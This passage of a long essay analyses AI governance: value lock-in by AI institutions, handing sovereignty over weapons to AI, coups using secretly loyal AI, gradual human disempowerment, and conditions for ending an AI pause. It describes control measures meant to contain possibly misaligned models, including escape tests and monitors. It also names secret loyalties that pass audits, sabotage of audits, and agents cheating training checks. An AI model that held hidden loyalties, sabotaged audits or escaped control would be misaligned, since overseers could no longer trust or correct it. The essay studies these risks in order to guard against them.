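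A singleton could end arms races and solve other problems that rival states cannot solve because they don't trust each other. Thorstad left this argument out when he questioned whether the time of perils would end. Bostrom also saw the danger that if the singleton goes bad, nobody is left outside it to put things right.

### How an order could last for millions of years

In *AGI and Lock-in*, written in 2022, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI able to do all the work people do would make it technically feasible to lock in an institution or a set of values almost permanently. Their argument has four steps:

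1. The founders record their goals in digital form. A written constitution leaves gaps, so they can also store minds that understand what they meant, either trained AI systems or emulations of human brains, and consult fresh copies when a hard case comes up.
2. The institution keeps many copies of this record and uses error correction to repair any that become damaged.
3. AI systems carry out the goals. Unlike human officials, they do not age or die, and other systems can compare them with the original record and replace any that have drifted.
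4. If most of the world's economic and military powers support the institution and give it the means to defend itself, no rebel or rival can overthrow it.

They conclude that such an institution could pursue its goals for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. They mostly claim that this is possible, not that it is likely.

A rough calculation shows why copying is the easy part. Suppose the institution keeps ten copies of its goals at distant sites, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of damage in any year, and repairs them annually. If the damage is independent, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is 1 in 10³⁰, and the chance over a trillion years is about 1 in 10¹⁸. But a common cause, such as a flaw in the repair software, could ruin every copy. If the chance of that is 1 in a million each year, the institution has a 63 percent chance of losing its goals within a million years.

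The argument depends much more on the third and fourth steps. The third requires verified alignment that survives every upgrade, with no blind spot that all the systems share. The founders would also need to hold nearly all the world's power and to want permanence. There may be no lock-in if several powers stay roughly equal or the founders decide to leave the matter open.

The institution could also fail by misjudging what its founders would have wanted. A mind stored in 2050 might understand them perfectly and still not know what they would have wanted for the strange societies of the year 50,000. If the institution updates the mind to understand the new world, it can no longer be sure that the mind has the old values. Without an update, the mind will apply the founders' words to things they never imagined. In either case, the institution might survive but not do what anybody had intended.

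Values could also become fixed without any central institution. A reader of *AI 2040* suggested that a religious believer might ask an AI assistant to "keep me faithful", and that others would copy the practice to prove their loyalty. Another reader replied that few people would choose a faith that could never develop. But the first reader's scenario does not require many people to plan that outcome, because the habit could spread through imitation and competition.

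### The handover in *AI 2040*

*AI 2040* contains a much more limited handover, in which people deliberately transfer some decisions to AI. The clearest account is *Introducing Plan A* by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text but is not one of its named authors. He describes the piece as his opinion only. It divides government into a policy layer and a "sovereignty layer". People keep the policy layer, where presidents and parliaments go on making ordinary decisions. Once everyone is very certain that the AI systems are fully aligned, perhaps around 2040, the systems take over the sovereignty layer, which includes final say over nuclear weapons. The AI would, for example, refuse to launch them if somebody staged a coup and ordered a launch for no reason.

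His reason is that the dangers remaining at that point, such as nuclear war or the collapse of the deal, would come from people. In the arrangement he describes, each country would give its AI systems its own values or let companies and citizens choose them, and the systems would bargain over any conflicts. If they could enforce their bargains against everybody, they would together form a singleton, though not a single machine with one set of goals.

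The scenario's headings run from "AI Alignment Is Now a Science" in 2038 to "Passing the Torch to AIs" in 2040, but *Plan A by AI 2040* observes that the scenario seems to carefully avoid saying the handover would be wise. *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A* calls the handover by far the most speculative part of the plan. In the passages the review quotes, agreements become more stable because lie detectors work on people as well as on AI, so a leader who means to cheat needs an excuse for refusing a test. The reviewer thinks there is about a 70 percent chance that lie detection will become reliable in time. Even reliable lie detection would not expose an AI that sincerely but wrongly believed it was aligned.

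The line between sovereignty and policy is also hard to draw. If a parliament votes to take the missiles back from the AI, that could be ordinary, legitimate lawmaking or the first move in a coup. If two people claim to have won the same presidential election and both send orders, even an AI that only guards weapons has to decide which of them is president. To draw these lines well, it would need sound political and moral judgement as well as loyalty.

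A similar requirement comes up in the discussion of *The Checklist*, a plan for AI safety. Before relying on AI in place of the best human experts, people would need evidence that it is not badly misaligned. The AI would also have to be good enough at philosophy and make a real effort on questions where almost nobody could check its answers. An *AI 2040* author, replying to a reader, accepted that this level of competence at philosophy may be very difficult to achieve and may not arise by default. The author called this a big concern and wished the team had thought and written about it more carefully. The main answer in *AI 2040* is that many people would have years to work on the problem with AI of roughly human ability.

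The scenario also includes an earlier handover, in which AI takes over safety research. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 Alignment Roadmap*, the default is to hand this work to the least capable AI that can do it, provided that people have made sure the AI is aligned and competent. The summary describes the reasons for stopping at that level of ability as fuzzy. Handing over research is much easier to undo than handing over weapons, because people can reject a bad paper but may be unable to overrule an AI that controls missiles.

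Richard Ngo, who helped improve the scenario before its release, would prefer a much slower handover. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* reports that its authors would too. Two years is very little time for ordinary citizens to understand such a transfer, and they can hardly consent to it without understanding it.

### Handing over nearly everything

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) would hand over far more. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* argues that AI should eventually make most high-stakes decisions, because it could be more virtuous, more intelligent and quicker to act than people. He wants AI to study moral questions and change its aims in response to good arguments, rather than preserve present values, because he believes that mistakes about ethics could deprive the future of nearly all its value. For example, some theories of population ethics favour creating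 vast numbers of people whose lives are barely worth living, while others imply that such a world would be worse than an empty one.

Before any handover, Bentham's Bulldog would want strong evidence that the systems are aligned, have stable preferences, are good at philosophy and do not want to lock in their current values. He would also want them to have a record of good decisions on smaller matters, such as running a company, and then to spend a period only advising on large ones. He compares the handover to electing representatives, but voters can dismiss representatives they dislike at the next election. An AI that keeps revising its values might avoid the rigidity of digital lock-in, but people could no longer decide which revisions to accept.

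He replies that the default future might exclude far more beings from power, especially digital minds if they have morally important interests. People could also keep control of the resources near Earth while AI decides what happens in distant space. That compromise would protect human self-government only if the AI kept to it after becoming powerful enough to break it.

### What the same machinery could protect

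Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's argument applies whether the locked-in goals are good or bad. Tyrannies have usually ended because a ruler died, soldiers refused orders, officials lost faith, or a foreign enemy won. A digital record of the ruler's goals survives his death, an army of loyal AI systems does not refuse orders, and a singleton has no foreign enemies. A dictator could also use the lie detectors that reassured the parties to a treaty to find out which of his generals had doubts.

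Ord counts such an outcome as an existential catastrophe, and in *The Precipice* he distinguishes three kinds of unrecoverable dystopia. In an enforced dystopia, a small group wants the arrangement and imposes it on everyone else. In an undesired one, nobody wants the arrangement, but people cannot coordinate to change it. In a desired one, people mistakenly want it, for instance because an ideology has persuaded them to rule out all later change.

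One critic of the AI Futures Project is alarmed by the surveillance that the AI deal would make possible. Governments would have physical access to most of what passes through the world's AI chips, in readable form, at a time when businesses and political campaigns could do little without AI. The plan allows at most the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips to run with a guarantee to consumers that nobody keeps their data, and the equivalent of up to 100 billion to run without one. The critic adds that the plan has elaborate measures to stop countries from leaving the deal, but none to make a government respect its citizens' privacy.

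A commenter argued more generally that for any plan that deals with the risk from AI without concentrating power, a nearly identical plan would concentrate power in the hands of those in charge, who have every reason to prefer it. One of the scenario's authors replied that the plan would still work with far more private use. The author also thought that, apart from a full shutdown, the likely alternatives would be worse for surveillance, because *AI 2040* would spread advanced AI among more companies and countries and let the public see how developers train it. That would make a secret takeover harder, but it would not stop several powerful governments from agreeing to exclude everybody else.

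### Seizing power with AI

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how a small group could bring about an enforced dystopia. Anyone who wants to seize a country today needs thousands of soldiers and officials to go along with it, and many of them may refuse or expose the plot. If each accomplice has a 1 percent chance of giving the plot away, a plot by 300 people has about a 5 percent chance of staying secret. AI could do the work of 290 of them, and a plot by the remaining ten would have about a 90 percent chance of staying secret.

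Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three main dangers:

- A head of state or company could replace human staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to one person and would obey illegal orders.
- A developer could give systems a secret loyalty that tests fail to reveal. Those systems might then pass it on to the successors they help to build, or carry it into the armed forces of a government that bought them.
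- A few people could have exclusive use of the most capable AI for planning, weapons design, hacking and persuasion, and so outmatch everyone who might resist them.

Estimates of how likely this is are guesswork. Members of the AI Futures Project put the chance of a company head using AI to become dictator of the world at between 2 and 20 percent, assuming AI itself does not take over. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, said in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that he considers concentration of power the second most serious problem with superintelligence, after loss of control. Rival companies, courts and branches of government might well notice and resist such an attempt if they had AI of similar quality, but this is much less likely if the plotters were far ahead.

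Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore recommend spreading access to powerful AI among several institutions and having governments buy military systems from more than one supplier. They also recommend that developers train AI to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and that independent auditors look for secret loyalties. Forethought's *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence* suggests testing whether a secretly loyal model could sabotage those audits, which matters because AI would probably do much of the auditing.

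*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes that an AGI project run by the American government have a board of technical experts, with authority from Congress to block the training of new models. It also proposes preparing detailed plans for responding to an attempt to seize power from within. *Liberty by Design* assumes that voters will one day elect a would-be tyrant, and calls for checks strong enough to survive that.

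These measures are much better than nothing, but a president who controls the armed forces may also control the people who inspect the military's AI. Requiring AI to obey the law also protects only as well as the law itself, which a would-be tyrant with a compliant parliament could change first. The alternative is to build systems that refuse even lawful orders if they threaten democracy, but the AI would then have to make the kind of political judgements that made the missile example so difficult.

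### Losing influence without a coup

People could also end up in a dystopia that nobody wanted. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that societies serve human interests partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people pass them on. If AI can fill these roles and spread ideas more cheaply, the economy, the state and culture can drift away from what people want, even if no AI system disobeys an order.

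Competition drives the process, because a company that leaves decisions to AI outperforms one that waits for human managers, and the others follow. As wages shrink, governments come to depend on taxes from AI companies and have more reason to please those companies than to please the unemployed. The companies can use their wealth to shape laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to reverse the trend. In *AI 2040*, only 8 percent of Americans still have paid work by 2036–37. A citizens' dividend makes everyone rich, but people who live on it cannot strike to defend it. Kokotajlo worries that governments have less incentive to care about citizens who are "just mouths to feed".

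Kulveit and colleagues compare this with countries that fund themselves with oil, where governments need little tax from their citizens and are often less responsive to them. Norway is an exception. It was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and its government still answers to voters. This suggests that good institutions can survive when the public loses one source of influence, if those institutions are already in place. But Norwegians continued to work, pay taxes and serve in the army, so the case doesn't show what would happen if a government no longer needed its people for anything.

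Critics can also object that aligned AI would prevent this, because if everybody had a loyal adviser that saw the trend coming, people could agree to stop it. But a company's loyal adviser would still recommend replacing the human managers, because the company would lose business if it alone kept them. Aligning AI to individual owners therefore doesn't solve the collective problem. Advisers might help people negotiate a solution, but only while voters still had the power to enforce it.

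Kulveit and colleagues propose safeguards that are less definite than those against coups. They suggest tracking how much influence people retain over the economy, culture and politics. Governments could require human decisions in important areas, tax income from AI and share the proceeds, and give citizens AI representatives to strengthen democracy. A country that acted alone would be at a disadvantage, since less cautious rivals would grow faster. An international settlement could remove that disadvantage, but it would need an enforcer, with the risks that involves.

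### Orders that later generations can correct

Several writers have looked for an arrangement that prevents catastrophe but leaves other questions open. Ord's long reflection is the best known. Robin Hanson objected in 2021 that preventing irreversible changes until the reflection ended would require something like a strong world government, which might never give up its power.

MacAskill has since proposed a broader goal, "viatopia", a condition from which society can steer itself towards a very good future, whatever that turns out to be. Unlike a utopia, it is not a finished ideal. It would have very low existential risk, room for many moral views to flourish, and careful ways of making major decisions. The long reflection could be one form of it. MacAskill had already described the central difficulty, which he called the "lock-in paradox", in *What We Owe the Future*. To keep the future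 open, people may have to lock in some rules, such as freedom of speech or a ban on seizing power, to prevent anyone from closing it off.

Separating powers is one way to protect such rules. *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* would divide enforcement between an international body and its member states, so that neither side depends on the other's good behaviour. The body could cut off access to the computing power and models it controls. States would have their own means, ranging from shared off-switches to action by a single state in extreme cases. The paper also notes that giving every country equally good AI does nothing to stop one person from taking over a country.

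The same idea could apply to the AI enforcers. Suppose five systems vote on each use of force, and each makes the wrong choice 5 percent of the time. If their errors are independent and three votes are enough, the group allows about 0.1 percent of unjustified attacks and blocks the same share of justified ones. If all five must agree, they almost never allow an unjustified attack, but they block 23 percent of justified ones. *AI 2040* would make voting less useful, because its transparency rules would lead every developer to learn from the same published research, making the systems' errors less independent.

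Sunset clauses instead limit how long power lasts. An enforcer's authority might lapse after 25 years unless the parties renewed it, which would give each generation a chance to object. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 with a 25-year term, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. That was probably good for nuclear safety, but it shows how easily a temporary arrangement can become permanent by consent. The Enabling Act of 1933, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament, is a much worse precedent. It was due to expire after four years, but an obedient Reichstag renewed it.

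The Enabling Act passed by the two-thirds majority that the Weimar constitution required for amendments, though the Nazis had arrested or driven out the Communist deputies and intimidated the rest. The power to amend is meant for correcting a constitution's faults, but the Nazis used it to destroy the constitution. Every political order that later generations can correct faces this problem, because the powers that let them correct it also let them break it.

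A simple model with invented numbers shows what is at stake. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the founders of a world order have made a grave moral mistake. While the order stays open to change, each century brings a 10 percent chance of correcting any such mistake and a 1 percent chance that someone breaks the order for good. After a certain time, people lock the order permanently, along with any mistake they have not corrected. The chance of a good outcome is then as follows.

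| Centuries before lock-in | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|
| 0 | 70% |
| 5 | 78% |
| 12 | 81% |
| 30 | 73% |
| 100 | 37% |

Locking the order immediately would preserve the founders' mistakes, while leaving it open to change indefinitely would make an eventual breakdown certain. The best date to lock it depends on how often breakdowns and corrections occur, which nobody could measure in advance, and the people choosing the date might be the ones who had gone wrong. It would be better to make breakdowns rarer over time without making corrections rarer. Separated powers, open debate and renewal votes might do this, but no human institution has lasted long enough to show that they can. An AI enforcer would make the choice more urgent. The order would be locked from the day of the handover unless people could take back the AI's powers, in which case the settlement would still depend on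 what they decide.

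## Conditions for ending a pause

A pause can provide the years it takes to build a secure state, but somebody then has to recognise that the work is finished. An exit condition is what must be true before a pause may end or its limits may be raised. A condition that is too weak lets developers build dangerous AI, while one that is too strict prolongs the pause until it breaks down, perhaps with nothing ready to replace it.

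The safest way to end a pause is to build its replacement, such as verified alignment or strong defences, while the limits on AI development still protect people from the replacement's faults. The next step is to relax the limits slightly and see how the replacement performs, keeping the inspectors and the power to stop development in case it fails. A lasting institution is a special case, because the treaty behind the pause can itself serve as the replacement if its members keep renewing it.

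### Four exit conditions

The Statement on Superintelligence (Future of Life Institute, October 2025) calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably. Polls can measure public support, and the campaign group PauseAI (2024) cites polls in which 64 to 69 percent of Americans favoured a pause.

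Surveys can measure scientific opinion. Scher and colleagues cite one from 2023 in which 38 percent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. That is not a consensus that AI is safe, but the statement doesn't specify how much agreement would be enough or who would decide whether it had been reached. If 90 percent of experts were satisfied and the rest included most of those who study AI takeover, a government could defend either ending the pause or continuing it. Many experts also work for companies that would profit from going ahead. Scientists may one day reach a consensus, but they would be judging a system that none of them had seen.

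PauseAI sets a stricter condition. It would forbid training general systems more powerful than GPT-4, a model from 2023, unless their safety can be guaranteed, and would allow superintelligence only under strong democratic control. An international agency would approve large training runs. Because the agency would have to judge a model before training, tests of the finished model could not provide the guarantee. Only a theory that predicts how a model will behave could do that, and no such theory exists. PauseAI accepts that alignment may be impossible. In that case it would keep the ban permanently, and the agency's member countries would have to keep enforcing it as AI became cheaper to build.

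Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed a weaker condition in 2023. In a world that shared his views, the pause would end once it was clear how to advance by some amount with negligible risk of catastrophe, and would resume before anyone went further. He thought that decades of alternating between small advances and pauses might be right. This condition is easier to check because it concerns only the next step, and developers could meet it many times. However, it depends on tests that reliably give early warning of danger, and it doesn't specify how much risk counts as negligible. Karnofsky disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president, so he has a financial interest in how strict such rules are.

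He also worried that a badly designed pause could end in much faster progress than if nobody had paused. A law might stop large training runs but allow better algorithms and more chips, which companies could use once the law lapsed or they found a loophole.

The MIRI treaty would last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues leave the details open but suggest four requirements:

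- Alignment researchers have a record, over several years, of solving the problems they set themselves.
- There is an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work.
- Strong controls prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous systems.
- A single project, monitored by the whole world, carries out further development with due caution.

The terms covering the controls and the project are more concrete than the others because inspectors could check them directly. The record of success is harder to interpret. Researchers would build it on systems too weak to take over, and Scher and colleagues themselves argue that humanity gets only one chance to test whether the methods still work on systems that are strong enough. Their treaty would make this problem worse, because its limits would block much of the research that might reduce it. Even if the evidence were good, either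 superpower could veto an end to the pause for reasons unrelated to safety.

In all four cases, the evidence will be better for a small step than for a large one. This favours raising the limits gradually, as *AI 2040* proposes.

### The sequence in *AI 2040*

The AI Futures Project calls its scenario "the least bad plan we currently know of". The account in *Introducing Plan A* makes it possible to follow the exit step by step:

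1. In the late 2020s, after several alarming advances, the American president proposes joint regulation to China. China agrees partly because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie.
2. The two governments take joint control of new chips and trace an estimated 98.5 percent of existing ones. They move these to licensed data centres that each side can inspect, using monitoring equipment that would take a year or two to prepare. Training stops during the negotiations.
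3. In the early 2030s, companies start training stronger models under a capability ceiling. Both countries raise the ceiling by the same amount at the same time.
4. In the mid-2030s, they hold the ceiling at about the level of the most brilliant people, and billions of AI systems work on alignment.
5. Around 2040, the handover takes place, and superintelligence follows soon afterwards.

During the fourth step, safety depends on control, which means keeping AI systems where they can do little harm even if they are misaligned. The connections out of the data centres are so slow that copying a model over them would take decades, and guards search everyone who leaves. AI systems from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour and report it to people. Researchers also deliberately create misaligned models to test whether they could escape. Nobody expects these measures to contain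 a superintelligence, which is why the capability ceiling is set below that level.

According to the scenario, AI that outperformed the best human experts would, without restraint, lead to superintelligence in about two months. The plan keeps the world close to that point for about five years, which leaves little margin for error.

The steps out of a pause have different conditions. People may raise the limit on AI capabilities if they can control the next systems, but they may hand over power only if the systems are aligned. Building superintelligence requires a plan that will provably work for much more capable systems. Scott Alexander writes in *Introducing Plan A* that if the aligned systems ask for time until 2100 to be sure the plan will work, people should wait. He says the scenario moves on quickly in 2040 only to keep the story going.

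Regulators still have to apply these conditions honestly. In some of the failures the paper describes, the monitoring works but the people who receive the results do not act on them. Officials defer too much to the companies they regulate, or approve a safety case because they want their own project to succeed.

### Plan A or a full stop

Plan S is a complete shutdown. In the versions the authors prefer, governments stop making AI more capable, spend several years working out a safe way forward, and then resume. Plan A also begins with a stop, so the main difference is whether people train stronger systems while the agreement lasts.

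The case for ending a pause is that the agreement behind it will probably not last. Alexander points out that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. A secret project using the untraced 1.5 percent of chips might succeed after a little more than a decade, and cheaper technology will eventually make any deal impossible to verify. *Plan A* argues that even a well-run Plan S could plausibly collapse within about ten years and start another race. In the discussion of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a commenter who appears to have co-written the plan put the chance that its deal would fail or seriously weaken by 2040 at about 50 percent. A long delay also leaves more time for other dangers, such as pandemics and nuclear war.

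*Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* says that Plan S is better if the deal is stable and training stronger AI early would help little with safety or would be too dangerous. Plan A is better if the deal is fragile and stronger AI is both useful and safe. According to the paper, alignment must therefore be hard enough to make Plan A necessary but easy enough to solve before the deal falls apart.

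Critics who want a longer pause doubt that people could control the AI systems in the fourth step. One argues that millions of AI systems as able as the greatest mathematicians would escape any political order, however open the research was, and that superintelligence would follow within a few years. The apparent author replied that all legal research would be public and regulated, and that a secret project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power the leading laboratories had before the deal. This is a good answer to the danger of people cheating, but a weaker answer to the danger of the permitted AI systems cheating.

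Scher and colleagues think a cautious developer might be able to use AI to solve alignment within a few years, but they call relying on this "an irresponsible gamble". AI systems may become too dangerous to use before they are capable enough to solve the problem. People would need either to align the more capable systems first or to get honest work out of misaligned ones, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could be confident of having done either.

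Other critics would make the stop harder to reverse. One person who spent months helping to produce *AI 2040* would prefer a halt of more than 25 years, or a version of Plan A that sharply restricts the supply of chips instead of building more data centres. He thinks that limiting chips might gain 15 to 30 years. A reader suggested destroying the factories that make advanced chips and the machines they use. One of the scenario's authors thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but he feared that negotiations to restart AI development would drag on while a secret project with 100,000 chips caught up with the paused frontier.

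I find the argument for a fragile deal more convincing than the argument for raising the ceiling early. Experiments by Chen and colleagues show that existing models can already do some alignment research, so governments could hold the ceiling where it is, use those models for several years and see whether progress slows. If it did not, they would have little reason to accept the extra danger of stronger systems.

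### Approval at every step

Carlsmith would apply the rules again at each new level of capability, and thinks it is misleading to imagine a single pause in which researchers solve alignment before the race resumes. The standard for approval could also change. If unapproved projects were catching up, for example, regulators might accept more risk from a careful developer to keep a reckless one from reaching the next level first.

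This arrangement suits the limited evidence, because each approval covers a system only somewhat stronger than those people have already studied. It would also allow useful products in the meantime, which Carlsmith expects would make governments more willing to join. After an objection from Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, Carlsmith conceded that a complete stop is simpler and may match what more of its supporters want.

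Rivals cannot judge each other's safety cases without learning valuable methods, so every approval raises the secrecy problem again. Carlsmith points out that each leak to a secret project would also shorten how long the whole agreement could hold. In his example, a project with 1 percent of the leader's computing power needs about four and a half years to catch up. If one safety case revealed a method that cut the computing needed by a factor of ten, the project would need only a little over two years.

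Withholding details from evaluators also causes problems. One evaluator, who helped assess the danger of losing control of AI at four leading companies, said the team had to decide in advance which facts would matter and justify each one it wanted to publish. The companies' lawyers reviewed the answers, and for months only a few colleagues could see everything. A friend of the evaluator compared the process to inspecting a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors. These companies were cooperating voluntarily, and a rival government would probably reveal less.

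*AI 2040* proposes publishing everything. Carlsmith mentions other possibilities, including evaluators from more neutral countries and AI systems that check a safety case without revealing its contents. Nobody has shown that these would satisfy a national security agency. One country or alliance could also impose the rules on everyone else and judge only its own systems. It would not have to share its secrets, but nobody outside would check its decisions.

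### When further waiting stops paying

Carlsmith warns against demanding formal proof or near-universal agreement before a pause ends. The world faces other dangers during a pause, so he would weigh the benefits of each additional year against its harms.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares the risks and benefits of launching superintelligence for people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could extend this to 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If the only choice were now or never, launching would lengthen the average life as long as the chance of killing everyone was below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. When people can wait for superintelligence to become safer, Bostrom usually finds that the best delay is less than ten years. Under many assumptions, he favors moving quickly to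 very capable AI and then pausing briefly before fully deploying it, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls this sort of argument for speed abhorrent in present circumstances. Carlsmith objects that it ignores everyone who might live later. The two sides are partly answering different questions, because *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* does not analyse which timing would minimise existential risk. In a note introducing the paper, Bostrom says he originally planned to do that analysis as well, but put it off and might never do it.

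A simple version of that missing analysis needs only a few numbers. Carlsmith suggests 0.1 percent a year for existential risks other than AI, rounding up Ord's estimate for the century. Suppose, purely for illustration, that superintelligence built today would have a 30 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, that safety research halves this risk every five years, and that a successful launch ends all other existential risk. After t years of waiting, the risk from AI is

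p(t) = 30% × 2^(−t/5).

If p(t) is the risk from launching AI in year t, and everything else carries a 0.1% risk each year, the chance of a good outcome is (1 − p(t)) × 0.999ᵗ. Waiting another year is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by more than it adds in risk from everything else. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* weighs the same two dangers and finds that an AI risk of a few percent could surprisingly easily be a rational gamble for humanity.

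In year 26, the risk from AI is 0.82 percent, and another year would reduce it to 0.71 percent. This reduction of 0.11 percentage points is slightly more than the 0.10 points that other dangers would add. A year later, the reduction is only 0.09 points, so waiting lowers the total risk until about year 27.

Suppose the deal also has a 3 percent chance of collapsing each year, and that a collapse starts a race with the original 30 percent risk. In year 11, another year of waiting would reduce the risk from 6.5 to 5.7 percent. But the 3 percent chance of facing a 30 percent risk instead of 5.7 percent adds 0.03 × 24.3, or 0.73 points, to the expected risk. The table compares the two effects in percentage points.

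| Year | Risk from AI | Gain from one more year | Cost from other dangers | Cost from possible collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 3.88 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| 11 | 6.5% | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| 12 | 5.7% | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| 26 | 0.8% | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| 27 | 0.7% | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.88 |

With a fragile deal, waiting is worthwhile only until about year 12, when the risk from AI is still nearly 6 percent. Someone who appears to be an *AI 2040* author estimated a 50 percent chance of failure over ten years, or about 6.7 percent a year. At that rate, waiting is worthwhile only until about year 8, when the risk from AI is 10 percent.

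Making the deal more stable would save more lives than timing the launch perfectly. If the deal cannot collapse and the launch comes in year 27, the total chance of catastrophe is about 3 percent. If the deal has a 3 percent chance of collapsing each year, the chance of catastrophe is 14 percent at the best launch date and 19 percent if the launch waits until year 27. Launching immediately would mean a 30 percent chance. A more stable deal would also make a stricter exit condition sensible.

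The sum leaves out several things that could change the answer:

- Safety research may not keep halving the risk. If it stopped making progress at 5 percent, further waiting would bring no benefit until somebody found a new approach.
- Superintelligence may not remove all other dangers. If it removed only half of them, waiting under a stable deal would pay until about year 32.
- Other risks may change during the pause. AI that helps people design pathogens would make waiting more dangerous, while better defences would make it safer.
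- A race after a collapse might not carry a 30 percent risk. It could be safer because researchers had learned from the pause, or more dangerous because there were more chips to race with.
- The pause or its end could lead to lasting tyranny, which the sum counts only if somebody includes it in the risks.
- The sum gives no weight to people who die while they wait. Carlsmith puts ordinary mortality at about 0.75 percent a year. If this replaces the 0.1 percent and superintelligence would end such deaths, waiting under a stable deal pays until about year 13. At Bostrom's rate of 2.5 percent, it pays until about year 5.

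Nobody can measure the risk from a superintelligence to within a few percentage points, so no government could use the formula to choose a date for ending a pause. Under Carlsmith's looser test, continuing the pause is worthwhile if another year reduces the risk of misalignment by 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight present lives receive. He thinks a pause could easily achieve this for at least a few years, though perhaps not for decades.

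### Barriers that end by themselves

An exit condition is useful only if somebody can keep the pause in place until it is met. If AI progress has instead stalled for technical reasons, governments cannot prolong the plateau to give alignment research more time. CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures* describes a plateau in which developers run out of good data and AI agents learn to cheat the automatic checks used in their training. Smaller and cheaper models spread, and by 2029 the result could be either a more resilient society or a wave of cyberattacks. In both cases, many more people have capable AI than before. If somebody then overcame the technical problems, governments would have more developers to restrain than when the plateau began.

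A plateau can also weaken the will to prepare. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord argues that the United States and China are more likely to agree not to build superintelligence if progress is gradual, because they can see the danger in existing systems. If progress stopped before those systems became frightening, leaders would have little new evidence to alarm them.

Control of the chip supply fails more predictably, because improving algorithms reduce the number of chips needed. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, one chip could do the work of 16 after about two and a half years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold, as much as nearly two years of ordinary progress. PauseAI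 expects that training a potential superintelligence will one day cost a few thousand dollars or less, and suggests limiting the publication of new algorithms and the improvement of hardware before then.

Governments need to draft the treaty, build the monitoring equipment and fund the alignment research while the plateau lasts. Suppose the plateau has a 10 percent chance of ending each year and these preparations take five years. If governments start at once, the plateau has a 41 percent chance of ending before they are ready. If they wait five years to see whether it lasts, the chance rises to 65 percent.
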